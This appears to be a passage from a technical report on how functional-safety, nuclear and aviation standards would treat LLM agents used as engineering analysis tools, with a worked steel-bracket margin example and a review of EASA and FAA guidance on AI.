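| T2 | Helps test or verify the design or code, and could miss a defect but not create one | Static analyser, coverage tool | Also document its behaviour, assess how it could fail, reduce those risks, and control its version |
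| T3 | Contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code or its data | Compiler | Also show that it conforms to its specification, and keep records of its validation |

Under IEC 61508, ways to reduce the risk from T2 and T3 tools include avoiding known bugs, restricting which functions people use, checking the output, and using a second, different tool for the same purpose. Checking the output reduces the risk but does not move the tool to a lower class.

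Version control is as difficult for a hosted language model here as it is under DO-330. The Association's checklist requires the project to be able to reconstruct any earlier baseline (an approved set of files), along with the tools and settings that produced it. The project cannot do this if the supplier retires the model. Each new version also needs qualification, and the checklist warns against assuming that a new version of a complex tool, such as a compiler, is unlikely to contain new faults.

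The scheme has a gap that affects the failure-rate agent. EL-Sayed points out that a modelling tool that generates no code falls into T1, even when a safety analysis depends on it. IEC 61508 then requires no qualification, no analysis of the tool's risks and no safeguards against its errors. An agent that needs TCL3 qualification in a car project could therefore face almost no requirements in a chemical plant. A cautious assessor might argue that the agent belongs in T2 because the failure rates help to verify the design.

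A third edition, close to publication, should narrow this gap. As EL-Sayed described it in late 2024, the draft adds a detection rating much like the automotive one and combines it with the kind of tool and the tool's impact on functional safety, which is graded from 1 to 4. The result is either a required level from TUS-1 to TUS-4 (TUS stands for "tool usage for safety") or no requirement. If the failure-rate agent counts as a tool that could miss errors, at impact 4 a full recalculation would lead to TUS-1 and a spot check to TUS-3. Strong detection would remove the requirement only at impacts 1 and 2, whereas under ISO 26262 it does so at every ASIL.

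The evidence also becomes harder to supply as the level rises. At TUS-1, the draft highly recommends a usage plan, a classification and user documentation, which an agent's user could provide. TUS-3 adds the tool's specification and its verification, and TUS-4 adds its architecture and module tests. The final text may differ from these slides. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the project entry for part 3, lists the final-draft stage for 1 June 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

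Railway standards have their own version of the T classes. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), EN 50716, covers software for signalling and equipment on board trains. It replaces EN 50128 and EN 50657. In *Railway Applications* (2024), Slovakia's standards office, ÚNMS SR, scheduled both for withdrawal on 30 October 2026.

According to *From EN 50128 to EN 50716*, a guide by the testing-tool vendor QA Systems, EN 50716 requires users to justify their choice of T2 and T3 tools for software at safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4. Like IEC 61508, it focuses on tools that could miss a fault or introduce one. The older EN 50128 also gave weight to detecting a tool's errors. EL-Sayed lists built-in detection, for instance through redundant code, among the kinds of evidence associated with that standard. For an agent, the nearest equivalent would be a separate program that calculates the same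 value and stops the process if the results differ.

### Where the bracket falls

None of these standards covers the strength of a bracket. IEC 61508 applies to electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and EN 50716 applies to railway software. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the software part of ISO 26262, covers only safety-related systems that include electrical or electronic systems in series-production road vehicles. ISO 26262 therefore doesn't require a tool confidence level (TCL) for an agent used to calculate the margin of safety of a steel bracket in a car.

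Unlike the margin, the force cap becomes data in the actuator's control software. Under IEC 61508, an agent that calculates the cap is a T3 tool, even if a person copies the number into the file, because T3 includes indirect contributions to the software's data. In a car, the same use would have impact TI2, and the tool's classification would depend on how well the project could detect a wrong cap. An agent could therefore fall in the strictest tool class for calculating the cap, even though these standards don't cover its calculation of the margin in the same run.

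The automotive method would still work for the strength calculation. A manufacturer could list the agent's possible errors and ask which check would catch each one. But this would be voluntary, and a good TD rating would not show whether the beam formula suits the real bracket.

### How the standards bodies are extending this to AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (January 2024), is the main published text on AI in safety systems generally. Most of it concerns AI that runs inside a product, but its scope also includes the "use of AI systems to design and develop safety related functions". It is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify an agent against it.

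TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by usage level and technology class. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition, assigns levels B1 and B2 to AI used only during development, with "an offline support tool" as the example. B1 applies if the resulting function can make automated decisions, and B2 if it cannot. The boundary is not entirely clear, but it has little practical effect because the report's summary table treats the two levels alike.

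The technology class matters more. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough but adequate additional methods exist. Class III covers AI for which the report identifies no adequate set of methods. According to the report, deep-learning models are likely to fall mostly into Class II or III. A language model on its own appears to belong in Class III, since nobody can fully specify or review its behaviour. An applicant might argue for Class II if the task were narrow and a conventional program checked every result, though the report contains no worked example of this kind.

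KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article by André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of a German occupational safety institute, raised two objections to the draft scheme. The first was that the classes depend on whether a technology satisfies safety standards, even though the report was written because those standards did not address AI. The second was that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the finished system is. Both objections still apply to the published version, which would give an agent the same usage level whether it worked on a warning lamp or on a train's brakes.

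The report also says little about how to qualify an AI tool. Its annex covers IEC 61508's recommended techniques, including certified tools and confidence from use, but applies them to the software developers use to build AI models. For example, it notes that the off-the-shelf programs people use in training are difficult to certify. This is a different problem from trusting a finished language model to calculate a failure rate.

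A successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, may address that problem. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for the first part, describes requirements on the use of AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions". The scope of TR 5469 does not include the word "verify", and adding it would cover agents that review calculations as well as those that produce them. According to the entry, the document is for use alongside existing functional safety standards, so it would add to IEC 61508's tool classes, not replace them.

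The second part will provide guidance and the third examples. The joint group developing the series, named in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, brings together AI experts and the IEC committee responsible for functional safety. The third part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. The series will consist of technical specifications, which can contain requirements but rank below full international standards.

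The most relevant part of the draft may be its appendix on AI tools. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, slides from a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, lists it as "Appendix C about AI Tool Classification and Qualification". The slides give only this title, with no criteria or levels, and committees often move or remove annexes before publication, so a user would be unwise to plan a project around this appendix yet.

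Carmakers also have ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers the safety of AI systems installed in vehicles, and its clause on tools concerns the frameworks and software that developers use to create those AI models. It would help a team that trains a network to recognise pedestrians, but it offers much less to a team whose agent calculates failure rates for a conventional brake controller, because the agent is not installed in the car.

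Clause 11 of ISO 26262 still applies to that second team. A third edition is in development, but ISO lists part 8 as a working draft whose comment period closed on 3 March 2026. The draft's scope still includes "confidence in the use of software tools".

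## How programs for engineering analysis are accepted

Most stress, heat and flow calculations fall outside the standards for software tools. When an engineer calculates the stress in a wing or the temperature in a pipe, the authority wants evidence that the wing or pipe is sound. Design-control rules determine who has to check the calculation and how, and model-validation rules cover whether the equations describe the real part. An LLM agent fits these rules more easily than it fits DO-178C, provided somebody checks every result.

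### Nuclear design control

Nuclear plants in the United States follow the quality assurance criteria in Appendix B to part 50 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50). Criterion III covers design control, including stress, thermal and hydraulic analyses. As reproduced in a booklet from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), it requires a check that the design is adequate, for example through a design review, an alternate or simplified calculation, or a suitable test programme. Someone other than the original designers must do the check, but they may work for the same organisation.

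Suppose the bracket holds the actuator of a cooling valve in a reactor, and the agent has reported a margin of +0.35. A second engineer could check this with an alternate calculation that starts from the bracket's strength. The stress reaches the allowable 270 MPa at a force of

270 × 3,000 / 150 = 5,400 N.

The bracket has to carry 4,000 × 1.5 = 6,000 N, so the margin is 5,400 / 6,000 − 1 = −0.10, not the +0.35 the agent reported. The check catches this error only if the engineer goes back to the load report. An engineer who copied the word "ultimate" from the agent's report would compare 5,400 N with 4,000 N and confirm the agent's figure. A physical test would also miss the error if the test engineer relied on the agent's report and stopped at 4,000 N.

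Criterion III has no separate rule for computer programs. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) provides one in NQA-1, its quality assurance standard for nuclear facilities. Audit checklists from EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reproduce the 2008 edition. Under paragraph 401, a program must be "preverified or the results verified with the design analysis for each application". An engineer can approve the program once, in advance, or check its results every time.

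For a program to be approved in advance, it must solve its mathematical model correctly within defined limits for each parameter, and the model must give a valid solution to the physical problem. For a conventional beam program, the limits might be forces up to 20,000 N and arms between 100 and 500 mm. Engineers test the program across that range against hand calculations, a proven program or published data. They can then use it on the actuator bracket without repeating the arithmetic, but they still have to justify treating this bracket as a beam.

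An agent has no comparable list of parameters. Its input is a load report, which can have any length and layout, and nobody can set upper and lower limits on wording.

NQA-1 also assumes that a preverified program stays the same until someone deliberately changes it. The user must document each change and the reason for it, get it approved, and run suitable acceptance tests. Moving the program to a different computer, or significantly changing the operating system, requires a new "in-use" test. A customer of a hosted language model may not know that either has happened. NQA-1 prescribes periodic self-checks for some programs, and the customer could similarly rerun a set of brackets with known margins every morning, but this would catch only changes that affect the results for those brackets.

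Checking each result avoids these difficulties, because it doesn't matter how the program arrived at its answer. The record of the calculation must still include the design inputs and their sources, the assumptions, and the name and revision of the program. For the bracket, the record must state that 4,000 N is a limit load and cite where the load report gives it.

The wording of these paragraphs may differ in later editions of NQA-1. According to *Safety Evaluation Reports Concerning the Revised Basis for QA Programs*, the NRC endorses the 2017, 2019 and 2022 editions, with some exceptions, in the latest revision of its guide on quality programmes. A plant has to follow the edition named in its own quality programme.

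### Commercial programs under Regulatory Guide 1.231

Nuclear engineers often want to use analysis software from a company that has no quality programme meeting Appendix B. They can do so through "dedication", which the NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Items for Use in Nuclear Power Plants* (2017) defines as a process for gaining reasonable assurance that a commercial item will perform its safety function. (In this industry, "qualification" usually means showing that equipment can survive conditions such as heat or an earthquake.)

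Regulatory Guide 1.231 applies dedication to design and analysis programs. It was the commission's first guidance on the subject, according to the NRC's *Acceptance of Commercial-Grade Design and Analysis Computer Programs for Nuclear Power Plants* (2016). In *Regulatory Guide 1.231*, a talk to nuclear auditors, Jackson (2017) lists programs for finite element, piping, seismic, thermal and flow analysis among the relevant kinds.

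The guide endorses EPRI's *Plant Engineering* (2013), a guideline from the Electric Power Research Institute, which describes three ways to use a program for safety-related analysis:

- Scenario A: the plant buys the program from a supplier whose quality programme meets Appendix B.
- Scenario B: the plant buys an ordinary commercial program and independently verifies the output of every calculation.
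- Scenario C: the plant buys an ordinary commercial program, dedicates it in advance, and then relies on its output alone.

EPRI uses the example of a machine shop to explain the difference between B and C. The shop can use ordinary commercial drill bits if inspectors measure every finished part. If nobody can measure the parts, the shop has to check the machine and the bits instead, perhaps before and after each production run.

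A program used under Scenario B needs no dedication, and EPRI classes it as non-safety-related. An agent could work in a nuclear design office today on these terms. The plant would verify each margin by hand calculation, with a comparable proven program, or against data from the technical literature. In the talk *Acceptance of Commercial Grade Design and Analysis Computer Programs*, Tannenbaum (2016), the guideline's project manager, compares this to the use of calculators, where one engineer prepared the work and another verified it.

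Dedicating an agent under Scenario C would be much harder. The plant has to identify the program's safety function, work out how the program could fail, choose the characteristics that guard against those failures, and verify each one. To verify them, it can test the program, survey the supplier, witness work at the supplier's site or review past performance. Tannenbaum lists characteristics such as the revision number, accuracy over a range of inputs, consistency over many uses, a structured development process and the complexity of the code. A plant could measure an agent's accuracy and consistency on a few hundred test brackets. But it would learn little about the trained parameters from reviewing the code, and it would have to repeat the evaluation for each revision of the model.

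However, Scenario B is practical only when users can verify the results; otherwise, the guideline directs them to dedication. Recalculating a bracket takes minutes, but independently checking the seismic analysis of a whole piping system may require a second model and considerable work.

The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide (DG)-1305* includes an objection from Robert Martin, who argued that software is incomplete until someone has vetted the settings left to the user. He wanted the guide to expect explicit instructions on the limits of use. The NRC declined and left the level of detail to the applicant. It had also agreed to state that the guide doesn't cover use of a program after dedication, which comes under Criterion III. That division is reasonable for a conventional program, where a person chooses the settings and a colleague can question them. Martin's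 objection matters more for an agent, which chooses many of its own settings, so the agent's dedication would have to cover decisions that the guide leaves to the user.

The guide wouldn't apply to the force cap. The NRC accepts the EPRI method only for programs that are not installed in plant equipment, and it excludes software tools associated with installed programs. An agent that writes the 3,600 N cap into the valve actuator's control software would probably count as such a tool.

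Regulatory guides are voluntary, and a plant can propose another method if it can justify it. The underlying rules may also change. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a 553-page proposal in July. In September, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) described proposed changes to licensing and oversight for existing plants as well as new applicants. Anyone planning to use agents in nuclear design should check whether the final rules alter Criterion III.

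### Aircraft structures

On a large aeroplane, the bracket's strength comes under an FAA rule, section 25.307 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The manufacturer must show compliance for each critical loading condition. It may use structural analysis only for the kind of structure for which "experience has shown this method to be reliable". Otherwise it must run tests at loads high enough to verify the structure's behaviour up to the loads it must withstand. The FAA's *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards* added the clarification about load levels. The FAA rule for large helicopters has the same condition on experience.

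According to the FAA, the rule's basic intent has not changed since the early 1940s. Engineers then did this work with slide rules, which helps explain why the rule concerns the method and the structure, regardless of who or what does the arithmetic. The beam formula has a long record on parts fixed at one end and loaded at the other, and an agent that applies it to the bracket can rely on that record as a person could.

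The record does not cover everything an agent might do. For example, it does not support using the plastic section modulus with an allowable stress meant for elastic bending. For finite element models, the "method" arguably includes how a company chooses elements, supports and loads. If so, little past experience would support the method of an agent that models every bracket differently, even if it used a well-proven solver.

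If experience doesn't cover the bracket, the manufacturer has to test it, and a passed test may still need correcting. Imagine that the sample happens to be made of stronger metal, which fails at 310 MPa instead of the allowable 270 MPa. The sample would hold until

310 × 3,000 / 150 = 6,200 N

and pass a test at 6,000 N. For flight structures with a single load path, the FAA therefore requires a material correction factor. Scaling the result by 270/310 gives 5,400 N, so the bracket fails after all. An agent that writes the test report could omit this factor as easily as the safety factor.

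The 4,000 N load also comes from a calculation. For large aeroplanes in Europe, EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* requires manufacturers to use in-flight measurements to validate their methods of determining loads, unless they can show that the methods are reliable. If an agent recalculated the load by a new method, that method would also need this validation.

Section 25.307 does not specify who checks the analysis. In the EU, a company that designs large aircraft needs EASA's approval as a design organisation. It must run a design assurance system in which someone other than the author verifies and signs each compliance document. EASA can then accept many of the company's documents without examining each one. The FAA delegates similar work to designated engineers and approved organisations. Since this arrangement depends on the company's people and procedures, a company that lets agents write strength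 reports should expect to describe in its procedures how it uses them and what the verifying engineer must check.

### Models and tools in aircraft systems

The force cap, which limits how hard the actuator may push, begins as a decision about an aircraft system. DO-178C applies only after someone has turned that decision into a software requirement. *Use of Models and Tools for Aircraft Systems Development* (AIR6276) covers the earlier stage. SAE, an engineering standards body, issued it in March 2026 to accompany ARP4754, aviation's guideline for developing aircraft and their systems. Its definition of tools includes products for the "automation of complex development tasks", which seems to cover an agent. AIR6276 is an information report, so it offers advice and sets no requirements.

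Users of AIR6276 first determine how much a model or tool contributes to a decision. They then consider what an error would do, and look for steps in the process that would reduce the risk. The two worked examples in AIR6276 are a model for analysing the control gains of a roll control system and a tool that checks the interfaces of an avionics network for problems.

For the actuator, the agent might be the only source of the cap, and later software tests would not catch a wrong value already in the requirement. The best mitigation is to recalculate the cap from the load report before anyone approves the requirement.

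### Solving the equations correctly and solving the right ones

NQA-1's two conditions for a preverified program match a distinction engineers make for all computer models. In modelling standards, the first is "verification", which here means only that the computer solves the chosen equations correctly, and the second is "validation".

ASME's V&V 10, first published in 2006, covers models of solid structures. Engineers begin by testing the code on problems with known solutions. They then estimate the numerical error in the particular calculation, usually by repeating it with smaller elements. Say an agent builds a finite element model of the bracket and gets these results, this time with the safety factor included:

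| Element size | Highest bending stress | Margin of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 176 MPa | +0.02 |
| 5 mm | 194 MPa | −0.07 |
| 2.5 mm | 198.5 MPa | −0.09 |

The coarsest model, with 10 mm elements, makes a failing bracket appear to pass, and an agent that ran only that model could not detect the error. The first halving of the element size adds 18 MPa to the stress and the second adds 4.5 MPa, a quarter as much. If the pattern continues, all further halvings together will add 4.5/4 + 4.5/16 + … = 1.5 MPa. The stress therefore approaches 200 MPa, which matches the hand calculation.

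Validation needs a real bracket. Engineers could glue strain gauges to it, apply 4,000 N and compare the measured stress with the calculated stress. If the bolts holding the bracket give slightly, the two values may differ no matter how small the elements are.

Neither verification nor validation would catch the missing safety factor. The stress is 200 MPa whether the agent applies the factor and gets a margin of −0.10 or omits it and gets +0.35, and strain gauge measurements would match that stress. The agent makes the mistake when it compares the correct stress with the requirement, so engineers can verify and validate the model thoroughly and still approve a bracket that fails the requirement.

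Two other standards cover how people use a model as well as its equations. Under ASME's V&V 40, published in 2018 for medical devices, users first define the question the model should answer. They then judge the risk from how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. If the bracket will also be tested to 6,000 N, the decision depends less on the model and weaker evidence may be enough. V&V 40 also has a heading for "use error", meaning mistakes by whoever sets up and runs the model. The most thorough check it suggests is for someone to reproduce the important simulations, which for a simple bracket again means an independent recalculation.

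NASA wrote NASA-STD-7009 after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. During that flight, engineers had assessed the damage from a piece of foam with a model whose test data covered only far smaller debris. The standard rates the credibility of a model's results from 0 to 4 on each of several factors. The factor closest to the bracket's problem is "input pedigree", which is how well the user can trace and justify the inputs. A figure of 4,000 N would score badly with no explanation and better with a reference to the page that calls it a limit load. The first edition, from 2008, also rated the qualifications of the people involved, which have no obvious equivalent in an agent.

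V&V 40 and NASA-STD-7009 are guides to judging evidence, and neither applies automatically to a bracket on an aircraft or in a reactor. A company could still choose to use them for agents. Both assess one use of a model at a time, so neither requires advance approval of the agent.

### Who is the author when an agent wrote the calculation?

Criterion III requires checkers "other than those who performed the original design". If an agent wrote the bracket calculation, a company could treat the engineer who ran the agent as the author, and a second engineer would then have to check the work. It could also treat the agent as the author and the engineer who ran it as the independent checker, which requires one fewer person. The text does not settle who counts as the author, since its drafters were thinking only of people.

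There is a case for letting the engineer who used the agent verify its work, since the engineer did not do the calculation and may look at it with fresh eyes. However, the engineer also chose the documents, wrote the instructions and perhaps approved the agent's plan. NQA-1's rules on software design address a comparable situation. They allow a supervisor to verify a subordinate's work only if the supervisor did not dictate a single approach, rule out options or set the inputs, or if nobody else is competent. EFCOG's checklist adds that cursory supervisory reviews do not satisfy the standard. By this test, an engineer who told the agent to treat 4,000 N as an ultimate load could not verify the result, but one who only handed over the load report and asked for a margin might be able to.

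Even then, treating the agent as the author leaves nobody answerable for the original work. Appendix B, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets an applicant delegate quality assurance work to "contractors, agents, or consultants", but the applicant keeps the responsibility. (The "agents" here are people or companies acting for the applicant.) In EFCOG's comparison of the 2008, 2009 and 2017 editions of NQA-1, all three assign achieving quality to the people responsible for the work and verifying it to others. They also require training for the personnel who do the work. An agent does the work of such personnel, but under the standard it can only be treated as a program. It is safer to list the author as the engineer who ran the agent.

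A second agent could help with the check, since Criterion III allows alternate methods of calculation, but a person would still have to take responsibility for the result. Another copy of the same model would be a poor choice because it could misread the same line of the load report. For the bracket, it would be safer and hardly slower for a second engineer to open the load report and the drawing, enter six numbers into a preverified beam program, and compare the margins.

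## What regulators have said about machine learning and design tools

Regulators have written a good deal about machine learning inside aircraft, reactors and medical devices, but very little about machine learning used to design them. A neural network that controlled the bracket's actuator in flight would be part of the aircraft, so the authority would want evidence about the network itself. The agent that calculates the bracket's margin contributes only its results to the design, and engineers can check those before anyone builds anything.

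EASA's concept paper on AI, which outlines what the agency expects to ask of applicants, focuses on operation and inspection. Issue 02, from March 2024, lists four examples under "aircraft design and operations": visual landing guidance, radio frequency suggestions for pilots, automatic taxiing, and an AI partner for the crew. All four would work during a flight or on the taxiway. The examples for production and maintenance cover corrosion inspections and damage detection in images. None of the listed examples involves stress calculation or other design analysis.

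Most of the guidance therefore applies to design tools only by analogy. The main exception in aviation is one paragraph EASA wrote in September 2026 about when an AI tool needs qualification.

### EASA's levels of AI

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI, based on the relationship between the system and its user. The last column below applies them to the bracket agent, which EASA does not discuss.

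| Level | What the AI does | The bracket agent at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Files incoming load reports by aircraft type |
| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decision | Proposes a margin, which an engineer accepts or rejects |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Writes the force cap into the parameter file while an engineer watches |
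| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Fills the whole parameter file overnight |

The levels suit a cockpit better than a design office. A pilot may have only seconds to notice a wrong decision, so it matters a lot whether the system has already acted on it. In a design office, months may pass between the calculation and the first flight, which leaves time to check it. An agent that fills a parameter file overnight would be at Level 3, but it does no harm if engineers recalculate every value the next morning. Even an agent that only proposes values, which would put it at Level 1, can do serious harm if the engineer accepts a margin of +0.35 without opening the load report.

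EASA's demands depend on the level and also on the safety impact, which it considers for conventional systems too, according to its comments in *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale article on the proposed rules. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of European and American policy by three industry engineers, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that EASA will initially accept machine learning only below the two most demanding assurance levels, A and B. Developers must also train the model offline by supervised learning, using examples with known answers. EASA does not relax its requirements when the learned part is a small piece of a larger system.

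If the actuator's control software is level A, EASA would therefore not currently accept a neural network in it. But the ceiling applies to what the aircraft contains, and the agent's 3,600 N would be an ordinary constant in the software. It is an open question whether EASA would extend the ceiling to a tool that supplies such a constant.

### Learning assurance

Nobody can trace a trained network's parameters to requirements, so EASA looks for evidence in the data and the training process. It calls this *learning assurance*. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote a definition of it as the planned and systematic work of showing that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The trained model must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to inputs it did not see in training, and be robust to noisy or unusual inputs.

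Suppose a manufacturer trains a small neural network to read a row of a load report and label the load as limit or ultimate, a distinction that determines whether the bracket passes.

The manufacturer starts by defining the operational domain, the conditions in which the network is supposed to work. Here that might be typed English reports in the company's own template, for static loads. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper, describes the domain as a proxy for traceability, since engineers can at least check whether a report was within the declared limits.

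The data has to represent that domain. The manufacturer might collect 6,000 rows from old reports and have engineers label them. EASA's objectives call for written requirements on completeness, accuracy and correct labelling, and for verification that the data meets them. The mix of examples also matters, because if 95 per cent of the rows are ultimate loads, a network that labels every load "ultimate" will score 95 per cent but omit the safety factor from every limit load.

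The manufacturer then divides the rows into separate sets for training, tuning and testing. Splitting individual rows at random would be a mistake, because rows from the same report tend to have the same status and the network could learn to recognise the report. It would be better to keep each report, and perhaps each aircraft programme, within a single set.

After training, the manufacturer measures the network's performance on the test set and must put numerical bounds on how well it will perform on new reports. The manufacturer must also show that the network did not get worse when it was moved from the training computers to the machine that will run it. Developers often round a network's numbers at this stage to save memory, which can make it less accurate. The training software needs qualification only if the manufacturer claims credit for it, and EASA prefers applicants to rely on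 it as little as possible.

The network may not keep learning once it is in service. EASA told Halldale that developers must train it offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented process, while the operator monitors the system for declining performance.

This is a lot of work for a program that distinguishes between two words, but a manufacturer could do it because it owns the load reports and employs people who can label them.

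### The same evidence for a general-purpose language model

If the manufacturer instead gave the task to a general-purpose language model on a supplier's servers, it could still define the operational domain and build a good test set. The manufacturer's unpublished load reports would be especially useful, because the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. Textbook problems would be much weaker evidence, since the model may have been trained on them and their solutions.

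The manufacturer could not supply evidence about the training data. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets, and whether the data is representative. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a documented trail from the collection of raw data, through the training runs, to the exact version in use. A customer of a language-model company has access to almost none of this information. EASA's objectives also require identifying the hardware and software libraries used for training, and the customer may be unable to do even that.

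The supplier could open its records to the authority in confidence, without showing them to customers. EASA's list of questions includes audit access and independent assessment. Even then, much of the evidence would not exist. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Nobody labelled the loads in that text as limit or ultimate, so there are no labels to verify. It is also hard to say what "representative" would mean for a model whose training text includes novels, forum posts and computer code alongside a few engineering manuals.

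A frozen model with published weights (its trained numbers) solves some of these problems. The manufacturer can compare a compressed version with the original, train the model further on the 6,000 labelled rows, and document that stage properly. However, the resulting model still depends on its earlier training. EASA warns that a machine-learning model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it, and evidence for the last stage alone doesn't cover most of that process.

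EASA's guidance is also limited to supervised learning, so it covers only part of a language model's usual training. Developers usually train the model on unlabelled text, then on worked examples, then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score.

The ban on learning in service is easier to meet, at least for the model itself, because its weights can stay fixed. But many agents keep notes from one job to the next. If an agent records that "loads from this department are ultimate", that note changes how it handles the next bracket, even though its weights are the same. A manufacturer that wanted to respect the purpose of EASA's rule would have to clear the notes after each job or put them under the same change control as the model.

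So the user of a general-purpose model can supply test results but not the data evidence that learning assurance requires. As a partial solution, the manufacturer could train the small network for the limit-or-ultimate decision, with the required evidence, and use it to check the agent on that decision. The agent's other decisions would still need another check.

### Where EASA's rules stand

EASA is turning its guidance into rules in two stages. The first is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The notice responds to the EU's AI Act, a general law whose requirements for high-risk systems EASA must carry over into aviation. Aviacionaldia's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) says the notice covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for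 systems at Levels 1 and 2. The framework applies to both supervised and unsupervised learning.

These specifications are general, and the second proposal is supposed to connect them to the rules for particular areas, such as aircraft certification, flight operations and air traffic management. This matters for design tools because a stress office cannot tell from a general specification which of its programs it has to qualify. In the terms of reference for the work, EASA lists holders of design organisation approvals among the affected parties and expects to amend all the related certification specifications. Companies that design aircraft are therefore clearly covered by the rules, but this does not settle how the rules will treat their internal tools.

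*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet issued its second proposal, which was planned for 2026. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses. Neither proposal was therefore in force, and the first could still change.

The concept paper has moved faster. EASA published the proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) says the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3 systems. It is the last concept paper planned under the agency's current AI roadmap. Like earlier issues, it is guidance that shows applicants what to expect, and EASA can refer to such guidance in individual certification projects before any rule exists.

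Issue 03 also brings large language models explicitly into scope, according to the post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. In Issue 02, EASA said it would count language models as "hybrid AI", a mixture of learned and symbolic techniques, but limited the guidance to machine learning and deep learning. The post describes Issue 03 as opening "a cautious door" to off-the-shelf models, provided that applicants keep to strict limits on criticality and evaluate the model's performance carefully.

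That would be a sensible concession, since nobody who buys a finished model can document its training. It appears to let applicants substitute performance tests for some of the missing data evidence where a failure would do limited harm. It would probably not help with the force cap for level A software. The post also reports that EASA restricts the guidance to AI built for specific jobs and considers artificial general intelligence impossible to certify at present. A general-purpose model in a bracket agent doesn't fit neatly into either category, so an applicant would do better to describe the whole agent and its one task than the model inside it.

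The industry standard for learned systems is also unfinished. EUROCAE and SAE have been writing it as ED-324/ARP6983. They began in 2021 with a statement of concerns, which concluded that traditional assurance methods were not enough on their own for machine learning. ELISA's June 2026 slides gave the end of 2026 as the planned publication date. The standard is for aeronautical products that contain AI, so it should do for a neural network in the actuator roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary code. A stress office could borrow its methods for data and testing, but the standard was not written for an agent that only produces calculations.

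### When an AI tool needs qualification

EASA treats tools as a separate line of work. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, shows "Trustworthy AI tools" beside the concept paper and the rulemaking in the programme for 2024 to 2027.

In the September 2026 paper, EASA proposes a risk-based filter, specific to each area of aviation, that would determine whether an AI tool in an approved organisation needs qualification. A tool may not need it if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If the organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level proportionate to the risk.

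EASA's paragraph follows the logic of DO-178C's section 12.2 but applies much more widely. It covers any approved organisation that relies on an AI tool for safety-related work, which would include a stress office. If an agent reported a margin of +0.35 and nobody recalculated it, the agent would need qualification even though no airborne software was involved. This would be a new requirement for structural analysis.

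Whether a check is sufficient would depend mostly on the meaning of "fully" and "independently", which EASA does not define in the paper. A spot check would presumably not be full, and a recalculation that took each load's status from the agent's summary would not be independent, but these readings are only a reasonable guess at how an authority would apply the words.

The EU already requires a second person to sign each compliance document. That signature might exempt a company's agents from qualification, depending on what the second person did before signing. EASA remarks elsewhere in the paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

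The paper does not explain how a company would qualify an agent that fails the filter. Aviation has no scale like TQL-1 to TQL-5 for tools used on structures. Learning assurance would be the obvious source of evidence, but the user of a general-purpose model can't provide all of it. For now, the only practical way to use such an agent in safety-related work under EASA's approach is to verify everything it produces.

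EASA wrote the paper to exchange ideas with other authorities. It is not binding, and its wording is cautious ("may", "should"). Still, it is the clearest statement a major aviation authority has made about AI design tools, and the later rules are unlikely to differ much from it.

Developers are already building tools of this kind. Ryan reported that Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification requirements, was one of the ten finalists in a competition EASA held in September. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to support the certification of new kinds of engine, with a scheme for making its data and models transparent enough to meet EASA's demands. Both deal with regulations and documents, where an engineer can look up the cited paragraph, which takes less effort than verifying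 a stress calculation.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA learns from individual applications and leaves general standards until later, whereas EASA wrote general guidance before approving applications.

Its main policy document is a 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, which followed two years of meetings with industry. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the roadmap tells applicants to work within existing rules and to propose new methods only where the old ones are clearly insufficient. It recommends starting with low-criticality functions. It also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, and limits the first approvals to learned AI.

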